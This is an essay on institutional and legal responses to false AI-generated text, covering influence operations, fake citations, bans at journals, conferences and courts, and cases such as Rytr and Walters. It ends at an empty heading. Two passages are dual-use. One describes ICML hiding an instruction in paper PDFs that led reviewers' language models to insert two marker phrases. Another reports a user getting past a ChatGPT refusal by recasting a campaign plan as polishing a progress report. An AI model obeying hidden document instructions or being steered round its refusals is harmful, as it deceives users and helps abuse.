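Several of these operations deceived readers about who was speaking. The fake think tank filled its website largely with real academic work. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One of the Chinese campaigns linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices while its operators posed as Americans. A truthfulness duty applied to each claim would miss much of this, but a rule against fake identities would apply even if every claim were true.

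Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for political clients, and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing went viral, and the operators seem to have preferred a lasting presence to a large audience.

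Fraud can do harm with far fewer readers than propaganda needs, because even one lonely person who believes a message can lose their savings. OpenAI's February report describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency and used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to draw Indonesian men into paying for invented "missions". The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

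Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money for people who had already been defrauded. It had ChatGPT make a fake bar association card, but most often asked it to translate messages to and from the targets. A model probably couldn't refuse these translation requests without also refusing many ordinary ones. OpenAI can detect patterns across many conversations that a model can't detect from one.

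Refusals don't always stop an operation either. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The posts OpenAI could find had almost no audience, so in this case the evasion did little damage.

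An obvious weakness of these reports is that the companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI can read what a scammer typed but usually can't see what the victim did, and it can't see people who use other companies' models. It also has interests of its own. One of the Chinese campaigns criticised the building of data centres, which OpenAI needs, and the report presents that campaign as an attack on American technological leadership. A company keen to make the threat look serious would have preferred higher engagement figures, which makes the low ones more credible, but low figures also make OpenAI's products look less dangerous.

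### Election deepfakes in 2024

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines every case in *Wired* magazine's collection of AI use in that year's elections around the world. Many people had expected generated media to mislead voters on a large scale in those elections, but Kapoor and Narayanan found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used generated presenters to avoid government reprisals.

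For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. For example, a campaign can hire an impersonator or put a misleading caption on an old video. They therefore think the demand for misinformation deserves more attention than the supply. Their cost comparison is probably the most outdated part of their analysis, because generated video is now much better and cheaper.

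*Wired*'s collection of 78 election deepfakes consists mainly of images, video and audio, so it is only indirect evidence about text. People can recognise a cloned voice as a clone if the candidate never said the words, but a generated leaflet looks like any other. Half of the collected deepfakes were harmless, but that is not a good estimate for election deepfakes in general, because *Wired* could collect only the cases that somebody noticed.

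Even so, this review also counted harmless uses, which the other records here don't. Charlotin's database omits briefs that a lawyer drafted with ChatGPT and then checked, and OpenAI's reports omit novelists who asked for a con man's letters. Such records can show that a harm is real and how it came about, but they can't show what share of requests is harmful, and the choice between a ban and case-by-case judgement partly depends on that share.

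### Slow damage to shared knowledge

Wachter and colleagues worried most about harm that builds up from errors too small for anyone to complain about. Invented references now provide some evidence of such harm. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in entries that match no real publication. Someone who looks up a fake reference there may find it listed and conclude that the work exists.

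Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can also pick up fake references from Google Scholar or reference-management software. An author who never uses a chatbot could therefore cite an article that a chatbot made up. Courts face a similar problem, because a judge who condemns an invented case has to name it. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases now mark such citations.

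Studies also show signs of the narrowing that Wachter and colleagues predicted, in which models favour whatever is already prominent. Real researchers named in invented references have on average 69 percent more publications than researchers named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI recommendations are responsible. But people who cite fakes tend to have published little, and newcomers may cite famous names with or without a chatbot. The comparison matched papers by date, field and length of reference list, but apparently not by the authors' experience.

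Nobody has yet shown that misleading generated text led a field to a false conclusion. The harm so far is extra work for people who check, and less reason to trust people who don't. This harm will probably last, because almost nobody is correcting the papers already published.

Better models may still make subtler errors. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on real court decisions that had since been set aside, and notes that AI can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues think that in science, citing a real article for a claim it doesn't support is already more common than citing an invented title. Software can detect an invented title in seconds, but somebody has to read a real article to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

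## Bans and conditional rules at journals, websites and courts

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, anyone could produce a plausible page of text in seconds, but finding the mistakes in it still took an expert's time. Websites, journals and courts quickly responded, some by banning generated text and others by setting conditions on its use. Several have since changed their rules, though not all in the same direction.

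### Stack Overflow's ban on generated answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, the site's moderators temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. They said that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". The answers usually looked good, and people who couldn't judge them were posting thousands. Only someone who knew the subject could find the errors, and the volunteers who checked answers could not keep up. Moderators could suspend a user for posting generated answers even if the answers were right.

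Later research supported the moderators' reasoning. Researchers at Purdue University put 517 of the site's questions to ChatGPT in 2023 and found incorrect information in 52 percent of the answers. In a small user study, participants overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time.

Stack Overflow's ban also took little away from readers, because anyone who wanted ChatGPT's answer could ask ChatGPT. The site offered answers from people who understood the problem, and a pasted ChatGPT reply made readers think they were getting one. The ban was hardest on people who used ChatGPT to draft an answer and then tested the code themselves.

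The ban was hard to enforce. Moderators relied on writing style, posting speed and detection software. In May 2023 the company that owns the site told them to stop suspending people based on most of this evidence, because it believed moderators were punishing honest users. Many moderators thought this made the ban unenforceable and went on strike from June to August, when the two sides agreed on what would count as evidence. The ban, originally called temporary, stayed in place, and moderators extended it to all generative AI, including its use to reword an answer.

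It's hard to say how much the ban helped. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to it. But the ban began five days after the release, so the comparison can't separate the ban's effect from ChatGPT's. Most of those who left had probably found that a chatbot answered faster. The case for the ban has weakened since then, because current models make far fewer programming errors.

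### Wikipedia's move towards a ban

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors took longer to reach a similar rule. For more than two years they failed to agree on a policy for language models and relied mainly on their existing requirements for sources. In August 2025 they let administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if it showed signs that nobody had reviewed a model's output, such as sentences addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. That November they adopted a short guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch.

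Wikipedia tightened its rules in March 2026, prohibiting the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content on the grounds that such text often breaks its core content policies. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing or to help with translation if they check the result. The policy also warns against punishing people for style alone, because some people write like chatbots.

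A near-total ban makes more sense on Wikipedia than it would for a chatbot. A chatbot serves novelists as well as patients, but every Wikipedia article is presented as fact, so editors don't have to judge the context page by page. The ban also excludes careful contributors who would have checked every sentence of a generated draft, but other editors can't easily tell them from careless ones without repeating the checks.

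### Science's ban lasted ten months

In January 2023 thousands of scientific journals ruled that ChatGPT could not be an author, according to *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* in Becker's Hospital Review. The *Science* family of journals, in its policy of 26 January, also barred authors from using text or figures made with ChatGPT or any other AI tool in their papers, and it treated violations as scientific misconduct. In *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, Purdy compared journals' rules and found that *Science* was the only one in the sample to forbid generated text.

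The editor-in-chief argued in *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (Thorp, 2023) that a scientific paper must come from, and be expressed by, "the wonderful computer in our heads". By that standard, a generated sentence is unacceptable even if it is true and the author has checked it. This made the ban simple to state, but neither better models nor more careful authors could ever make generated text acceptable.

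The *Science* journals dropped their ban on ChatGPT-authored papers on 16 November 2023. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), they called their earlier position "very restrictive" and allowed AI as a writing aid if authors disclosed its use in the cover letter and the acknowledgements. Authors also had to give the full prompt and the version of the tool, according to a copy of the article on EdCentral. Generated images still needed an editor's permission.

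Most large publishers now permit generated text if authors disclose it, according to a guide by the MIT Communication Lab (2023, updated November 2026). Manusights, a commercial site that advises authors, says current rules require them to declare AI use for drafting and translation but not for copy-editing.

Disclosure rules let honest researchers use the tools, including those who write in a second language, but are weak protection against false text. An author who pastes in references without looking them up is unlikely to be careful about declaring AI use in the acknowledgements, and a reviewer can't tell from a truthful declaration whether anyone checked the references. Disclosure could even count against honest authors if reviewers, like Altay and Gilardi's participants, mark down accurate text that carries an AI label.

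### A conference's one-year precaution

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main places where AI researchers publish, also tried a ban. Its 2023 call for papers prohibited submissions containing text from a language model unless the text was part of the experimental analysis. That wording seemed to rule out even help with grammar. VentureBeat quoted a doctoral student who did not understand "this blanket ban" on a tool useful to non-native English speakers.

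ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* then narrowed the ban to text that a model had produced entirely, so authors could still use models to edit or polish their own writing. ChatGPT was less than two months old, and nobody had settled whether its output was original or who owned it. The organisers planned no automated checks. They would investigate a paper only if somebody raised a significant concern, and would then treat it like suspected plagiarism.

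ICML dropped the ban the next year. Its 2024 call allowed authors to use language models as a writing aid and made them fully responsible for the result, including any invented facts. The organisers had described the ban from the start as a cautious rule for one year, so its removal doesn't mean it failed. A short ban can be a sensible way to gain time when nobody knows how a tool will affect the work.

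Penalties for authors have since become heavier. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, warned that a low-quality generated submission could lead the conference to reject every paper by any of its authors, even those who didn't know about the problem. This gives the head of a large laboratory a strong reason to read what students submit, but it can also punish a student for a co-author's carelessness on a different paper.

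Another large conference, ICLR, rejects papers for extensive undisclosed use of language models, partly because such use often leads to false claims and invented references. It uses detection software to help choose which papers to examine and relies on senior reviewers to identify the problems.

### arXiv limits the flood

The preprint server arXiv publishes papers before peer review, after a quick check by volunteer moderators. It has never banned generated text. Authors can use AI if they report significant use and take responsibility for the contents. But the number of papers has grown so quickly that arXiv has added four restrictions in a year.

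| Date | Restriction | Does it depend on AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science review articles and position papers need peer review first | No |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one | No |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year suspension | Yes |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration | No |

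*Attention Authors* (2025), an arXiv announcement, requires a journal or conference to have accepted a review article or position paper before arXiv will consider it. arXiv introduced the rule because these papers had become easy to generate. Review articles summarise other people's research and position papers argue for an opinion, so neither needs an experiment. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that it received hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

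arXiv's peer-review requirement resembles a blanket restriction, since it applies equally to a review that a professor spent a year writing by hand. It saves moderators from guessing how an author wrote the text and leaves the laborious checking to journals. The professor mainly loses time, because the review can still appear on arXiv after peer review. The delay does more harm to a position paper on a current dispute, which may be out of date by then.

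arXiv's May rule concerns a failure to check. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said the penalty applies where there is "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results". According to 404 Media, the examples included invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to replace the figures in a table with real ones. After the year's suspension, authors would have to get their papers through peer review before posting them.

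arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat more flexible system to CERN Courier (2026). Only some suspended authors have to pass peer review first, depending on what they did, and the requirement typically ends after three papers. Software flags suspicious submissions, and readers can report ones that get through. If someone adds a colleague's name without permission, arXiv does not hold the colleague responsible.

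An invented reference is good evidence for a rule of this kind because a moderator can look it up. It doesn't conclusively prove that the author used a chatbot, since people also copy fake references from Google Scholar, but it does show that the author failed to check the citation. The rule also doesn't penalize authors who used a model for every paragraph and then verified the result.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quoted one of them, who pointed out that arXiv exists to share papers quickly and checking their quality isn't part of its stated mission.

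By September the number of submissions had become arXiv's main problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions that month, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and nearly 9,000 requests for support. Gault (2026) quotes Dietterich complaining that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many weak papers and delaying everyone else's, sometimes by weeks. arXiv therefore introduced its monthly limit on 1 October as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

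In October submissions rose again, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. Over the previous two years the monthly total had grown by nearly 3 percent a month on average. The cap may have slowed the growth a little, or October may just have been an ordinary month. The total is a poor measure of the cap's success, because the cap was meant to stop a few people from taking up most of the moderators' time. The time a typical author now waits would be a better measure.

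### What detectors get wrong

Enforcing a ban on generated text requires some way of recognising it, and the early detectors were bad at this. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, caught 26 percent of AI-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy.

If a journal had run that detector on 1,000 submissions, 100 of them written by AI, it would have flagged 26 of the AI-written papers and 81 of the human-written ones. About three-quarters of the flagged papers would therefore have been written by people.

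Detectors would have put non-native English speakers, who had the most to gain from a language model's help, at much greater risk of false accusation than other writers. In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford tried seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words.

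Detectors have improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested several in 2025 and found that the best one, Pangram, almost never mislabeled human or AI writing in medium and long passages. Even so, a low error rate can produce many false accusations if an institution checks enough text. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 40 false accusations among 40,000 human-written reviews.

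Even an accurate detector only identifies where the words came from. It can't distinguish an invented trial from a real one, or a draft that the author checked from one that nobody read. Detection is even less useful under a rule that allows some uses of AI, because the software may flag a permitted use. ICML's organisers had to deal with this problem when they wrote rules for peer reviewers.

### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

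By 2025 ICML allowed authors to write with language models but still largely barred reviewers from using them. Reviewers decide which papers to accept, so a careless generated review can keep a researcher's paper from being published. For 2026 the organisers considered a uniform ban and surveyed past reviewers about it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred permission. About 40 percent said they would be hampered without AI help in writing and might stop reviewing. These figures are rough because only 224 of the 1,600 people contacted replied.

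The organisers adopted both a ban and a conditional rule. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related research and polish the finished review, but not to assess the paper or draft the criticism. Authors could insist on reviewers who followed Policy A, but any author who did so and was also reviewing had to be willing to follow it too.

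Policy B allowed reviewers to polish their text, which ruled out some detectors. Under Policy A, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF instead of using ordinary detectors. A person would not see the instruction, but a language model would read it and be directed to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases was almost certainly written by a model.

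*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had been told to follow Policy A. Someone checked every case by hand. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because their designated reviewers had broken the rule. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 chance of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews.

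They were much less sure how many violations they had missed. Most of the models they tried followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time, but news of the instruction got out early, and a reviewer could escape detection by rewriting the model's text. The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among Policy A reviewers must have been higher, even though all of them had chosen the ban or said they could accept it.

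The organisers also did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews. A blanket restriction ignores quality by design, and it can be fair when people have agreed to it. But the number of violations doesn't measure how much bad reviewing the ban prevented.

The ICML policy for 2026 allowed the organisers to assign some reviewers to one rule or the other at random, provided this respected the authors' choices, and to compare the outcomes. None of the other changes described here, including those at *Science* and Stack Overflow, had a control group. Models improved and people learned new habits while the rules were changing, so a fall in bad text after a ban could have happened anyway, and a rise could have been larger without the ban.

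A ban was a reasonable bet for Stack Overflow, because its moderators faced answers that took little effort to write but a lot to check, and readers could get the same text elsewhere. The case was weaker at *Science* and ICML, where a ban on generated text threatened many more legitimate uses and authors were already held responsible for what they signed. Wikipedia's later ban shows that institutions don't always loosen their rules as they learn more about the tools.

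### The duty to check a court filing

US federal courts already had a rule that applies however a filing was written. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule covers lawyers who rely on a chatbot, a trainee or their own memory, and people who represent themselves.

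The first well-known American sanctions for AI-invented cases came under this rule. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance". The lawyers' worst mistake was to keep defending the invented cases.

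Some judges also set specific rules for AI. A few weeks before that decision, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not drafted any part of a filing with generative AI or that a person had checked the generated parts against a traditional source. Judge Michael Newman in Ohio banned AI in preparing filings, except for legal and internet search engines. That exception is less clear than when he wrote it, because the main legal databases and search engines now produce generated answers themselves.

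A certificate repeats a duty that lawyers already have, but it can still be useful as a warning. One of the lawyers in *Mata* said he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases, and a form that mentioned the danger might have led him to check them. But every judge can write a different certificate, so a lawyer who works in several courts has to keep track of which courts require a declaration, what each counts as generative AI, and whether the use of a spelling checker must be declared.

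In November 2023, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate about AI use in all its cases. It dropped the idea in June 2024, after many lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. The court applied those rules in February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, when it ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief drafted partly with AI that contained invented quotations and misstated the record. The lawyer's evasive answers made things worse, as they had in *Mata*.

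The general duty also covers errors that a ban on AI would miss, such as a lawyer's own misreading of an old case. But courts enforce it only after someone notices the error, and it assumes that the person who signed could have checked, which people without lawyers often can't. A ban would take away the only help some of them have, and a fine may be their first warning. Courts could instead check each citation against a database when a document arrives and return the document if a cited case doesn't exist. This would catch invented cases before anyone relied on them, but not real cases cited for the wrong point.

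## Legal cases on fake reviews, false personal data and defamation

A journal can only keep generated text out of its own pages, but a regulator can sometimes stop people from producing it. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned a company from offering a tool that wrote customer reviews, then lifted the ban a year later. Most other legal disputes have started with a false statement about a particular person, company or price. Context matters more in those cases, because the law takes into account what the text was for and what its reader could reasonably believe.

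### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing service. In 2024, a $29 monthly subscription gave users unlimited text from any of its 43 tools, which drafted things such as emails, song lyrics and story plots. One tool, "Testimonial & Review", drafted customer reviews. The user entered a product name or some keywords and picked a tone, and Rytr returned up to three versions.

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Rytr's tool drafted reviews containing details that the user had never supplied. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, quotes the complaint's conclusion that reviews posted from these drafts "would almost certainly be false". The FTC's majority charged Rytr with giving its users the means to deceive, and with an unfair practice that harmed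 consumers and had no real benefits. The majority also said the tool had little or no legitimate use.

The usage figures are the best support for that view. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) repeats the complaint's figures that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews, 114 had generated more than 1,000, and 630 had generated more than 100. Someone who reviewed one purchase a day would need 27 years to reach 10,000. Holyoak objected that the complaint didn't say what period these drafts covered, but conceded in a footnote that some of the heavy users' drafts seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them.

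Another argument for acting against the tool is that fake reviews are hard to detect and trace. According to the National Law Review, the FTC believed that the reviews looked too authentic for consumers to tell them from real ones. An investigator would have the same trouble. Users would have to copy a draft to another website to post it, and nothing there would show that Rytr had written it. Honest businesses lose sales to fake reviews whether or not anyone can trace them, and stopping the tool from generating them avoids having to find them one at a time.

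The FTC voted 3–2 to bring the case against Rytr, which settled, so no court tested the claims. The final order of 16 December 2024 banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or promoted as doing so. This was a blanket restriction because it denied the service to honest and dishonest customers alike. But it bound only Rytr, and anyone could still ask a general chatbot for the same review.

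Holyoak thought the ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law. The FTC could have ordered Rytr to use only details that the customer supplied and to cap the number of reviews per account. Those limits would have stopped the 24 heaviest users without taking the tool away from someone who wanted help writing a single review of a shampoo they had bought.

### Why the FTC lifted the ban

The FTC set the ban aside in December 2025. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5, but the order does not defend fake reviews.

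A company can break that law by supplying someone else with the means to deceive. The principle goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers did not. The 2025 order lists three situations in which a company can be liable in this way and finds that Rytr's case matches none of them. The examples in the table come from Ferguson's dissent.

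| Situation | Example | Why the FTC thought Rytr's case was different |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material | The organiser of a pyramid scheme writes false claims for recruits to repeat | The complaint didn't accuse Rytr of creating deceptive marketing itself |
| The product is inherently deceptive | A dealer supplies shops with mislabelled art | A customer could use the tool for an editable first draft of an honest review |
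| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will deceive people | A clockmaker licenses its famous name to a firm that it knows is fooling customers | The complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or that anyone had published a review |

The finding about knowledge is the easiest to dispute, because "reason to know" is enough. A company whose records show 10,000 reviews from one account has some reason to wonder what they are for. According to the order, the complaint never connected those records to a published review, let alone a deceptive one. That objection is fair, but a better investigation might have met it. The case would have been far stronger with one posted fake traced to a Rytr account and evidence that staff had noticed how much the account produced.

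Ferguson argued that the majority's theory threatened free speech and would also condemn the makers of pencils, typewriters and word processors, since people can write fake reviews with those too. The comparison is weak because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, invented the customer's experience.

Holyoak thought that even the invented details could be useful. For instance, a draft review of dog shampoo might mention shedding, which reminds the owner that the dog now sheds more. The owner then corrects the draft, so the finished review is both honest and more informative. This is plausible for a careful user, but a hurried one would post the draft unchanged. The FTC had no evidence in either year of how many users were careful.

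The missing evidence affects the two charges differently. On the deception charge, a tool with a legitimate use isn't inherently deceptive, even if most of its buyers abuse it. The unfairness charge is closer to the comparison in the formal models, because the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC had counted drafts rather than injuries and had no figures for benefits.

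The timing of the case's reopening was political. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and try to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Ferguson had become chairman by then, and President Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March. The FTC voted 2–0 to lift the ban. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* calls the case an "obvious choice", given the earlier dissents.

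Ferguson and Holyoak had made the legal argument in September 2024, before the plan existed and while they were in the minority. It prevailed because the commission's membership changed. Rytr agreed to both the ban and its removal, so no court has decided which side was right, and a later commission could try the original theory again.

### A rule about the review instead of the tool

In August 2024, a month before the Rytr complaint, all five commissioners voted for a rule against fake reviews themselves. A business may not write, create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. It also may not buy such reviews of its own products if it knew or should have known they were fake. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on businesses that knowingly break the rule. The rule took effect that October and stayed in place after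 the Rytr reversal.

The rule applies regardless of who or what wrote the review. If loravexine were a real drug and its maker posted praise from an invented patient, the company would break the rule whether a chatbot or an employee had written the praise. But a real patient could lawfully post an honest account drafted by a chatbot.

This targets the deception much more precisely than the Rytr order did. But the FTC can act only after a business has created or bought a fake review, and in practice someone has to recognise it first. If readers can't tell good fakes from genuine reviews, many fakes will go unpunished, which strengthens the case for restricting the tools.

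### When personal data must be accurate

Unlike consumer law, which protects people who read a false statement, data protection law protects the people it describes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart require organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". That phrase makes the accuracy principle context-sensitive. A historical archive can keep an out-of-date address, but a bank sending statements needs the current one.

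In April 2024, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the position in its *Generative AI third call for evidence* that a generative AI model's purpose determines how accurate its output must be. A model that helps game designers with storylines may attach invented facts to real people, but one that summarises customer complaints has to get the customers' details right. The more an organisation uses a model to make decisions about people, or the more its users rely on it for information rather than inspiration, the more important accuracy becomes.

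A developer can't avoid the principle just by calling its product creative. If a model is too inaccurate for factual use, the ICO expects the developer to prevent that use, for example by setting limits in its contracts, monitoring what customers do, or labeling the output as possibly false. The developer should also study whether users understand what they have been told.

The ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* reports replies from 25 organisations and one member of the public. Only nine of these came through the ICO's survey, too few to show much about opinion in any industry. Four agreed with the ICO's analysis and four were unsure. In written comments, technology companies, creative industries and financial firms broadly accepted that accuracy should depend on purpose, but disagreed about who was responsible for it. AI developers pointed to the businesses and consumers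 who choose how to use a model, while a respondent from finance thought developers were still mainly accountable.

Respondents from the creative industries also questioned the exemption for creative work, because a story that uses a real artist's likeness can misrepresent the artist. A law firm replied that such content isn't presented as fact. Another law firm worried that if disclaimers were enough to comply, developers would spend less on making their models accurate. The ICO largely kept its position.

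People also mix requests for inspiration with requests for information, which is a harder problem. A game designer might ask a chatbot for a plot about a real politician's secret past and then, two messages later, ask whether the politician was ever arrested. The ICO's test works well for a company that sells a tool for one job, but a general chatbot has no single purpose, so the required accuracy has to change from one question to the next. The model must then detect the change, and the designer must remember which parts of its answers are fiction.

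### A false murder story about a private citizen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out that ChatGPT was right about his home town and the number of his sons, and nearly right about the age gap between them. Those details would make the story more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

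The Vienna-based privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. The ICO's standard clearly requires accuracy here, because "Who is this person?" is a request for information. Almost the same paragraph could have been harmless if a crime novelist had asked for a story about an imaginary father.

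It is less clear that OpenAI broke the law. In its complaint, noyb quickly concludes from the falsehood that there was a violation, but the GDPR requires reasonable steps, which a company can take and still make a mistake. noyb also treats OpenAI's warning that output may be inaccurate as an admission that its models can't comply. If a regulator fully accepted that argument, it would be hard for anyone to offer a general chatbot in Europe. A narrower ruling could require a chatbot to search for reliable sources before it describes a private person and, if it finds none, to say that it doesn't know.

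heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer repeats the false murder story, a change noyb attributes to web search. In an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could block certain prompts but not correct the data.

The case was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it. According to noyb, Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now the lead authority. noyb had wanted to avoid this, arguing in its complaint that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real say over the model and accusing the Irish regulator of offering companies "protection by inaction".

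Data protection law has one large advantage for someone in Holmen's position, because he doesn't have to show that anyone else saw the story. He would have to show this in a defamation claim, since defamation law protects his reputation in the eyes of others.

### A journalist who knew better

In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about Mark Walters, an American radio host. The journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked it to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Tedone (2026) notes in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a summary. The summary falsely said the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

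Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have concluded. Riehl had more reason than most readers to doubt the accusation. He sat on the foundation's board, had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that the model's training data ended before the lawsuit began, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

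The judge also found that OpenAI had been neither negligent nor reckless, and that Walters could recover no damages. Walters had argued that OpenAI was at fault because it promoted ChatGPT for research while knowing it could hallucinate. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

The case does not establish that a disclaimer always protects the company. Suppose ChatGPT had given the same summary to a business that was thinking of advertising on Walters's programme and knew nothing about the foundation. The business would have seen the same warning, but much of the court's reasoning about the reader would not have applied. The business might also have decided not to advertise, which would have given Walters a loss to claim for.

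Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $100 million. It says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview, the AI-generated summary above search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota courts in January 2026.

### What warnings Google's users saw

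Google relied on *Walters* when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware. Starbuck complained of 22 false statements that Google's AI products made between August and October 2025, many about invented crimes. Google argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the answers. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July 2026. Adams had no evidence yet of which warnings Google had shown to whom, whereas *Walters* had ended after both sides gathered evidence about what one reader saw and knew. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

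Both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure, so he will eventually have to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Starbuck says Google received two letters from him before the first of the 22 statements and did nothing, whereas OpenAI had no warning of what ChatGPT would invent about Walters. A company that ignores a specific complaint is in a much worse position than one that knows only that its model sometimes makes things up.

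Some of Starbuck's other evidence looks weak. He alleges that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users, but that figure came from Google's AI and could easily be another hallucination. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI on this point after calling it a habitual liar. Adams let the figure stand because the question at this stage was only whether it was possible.

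### A customer's right not to double-check

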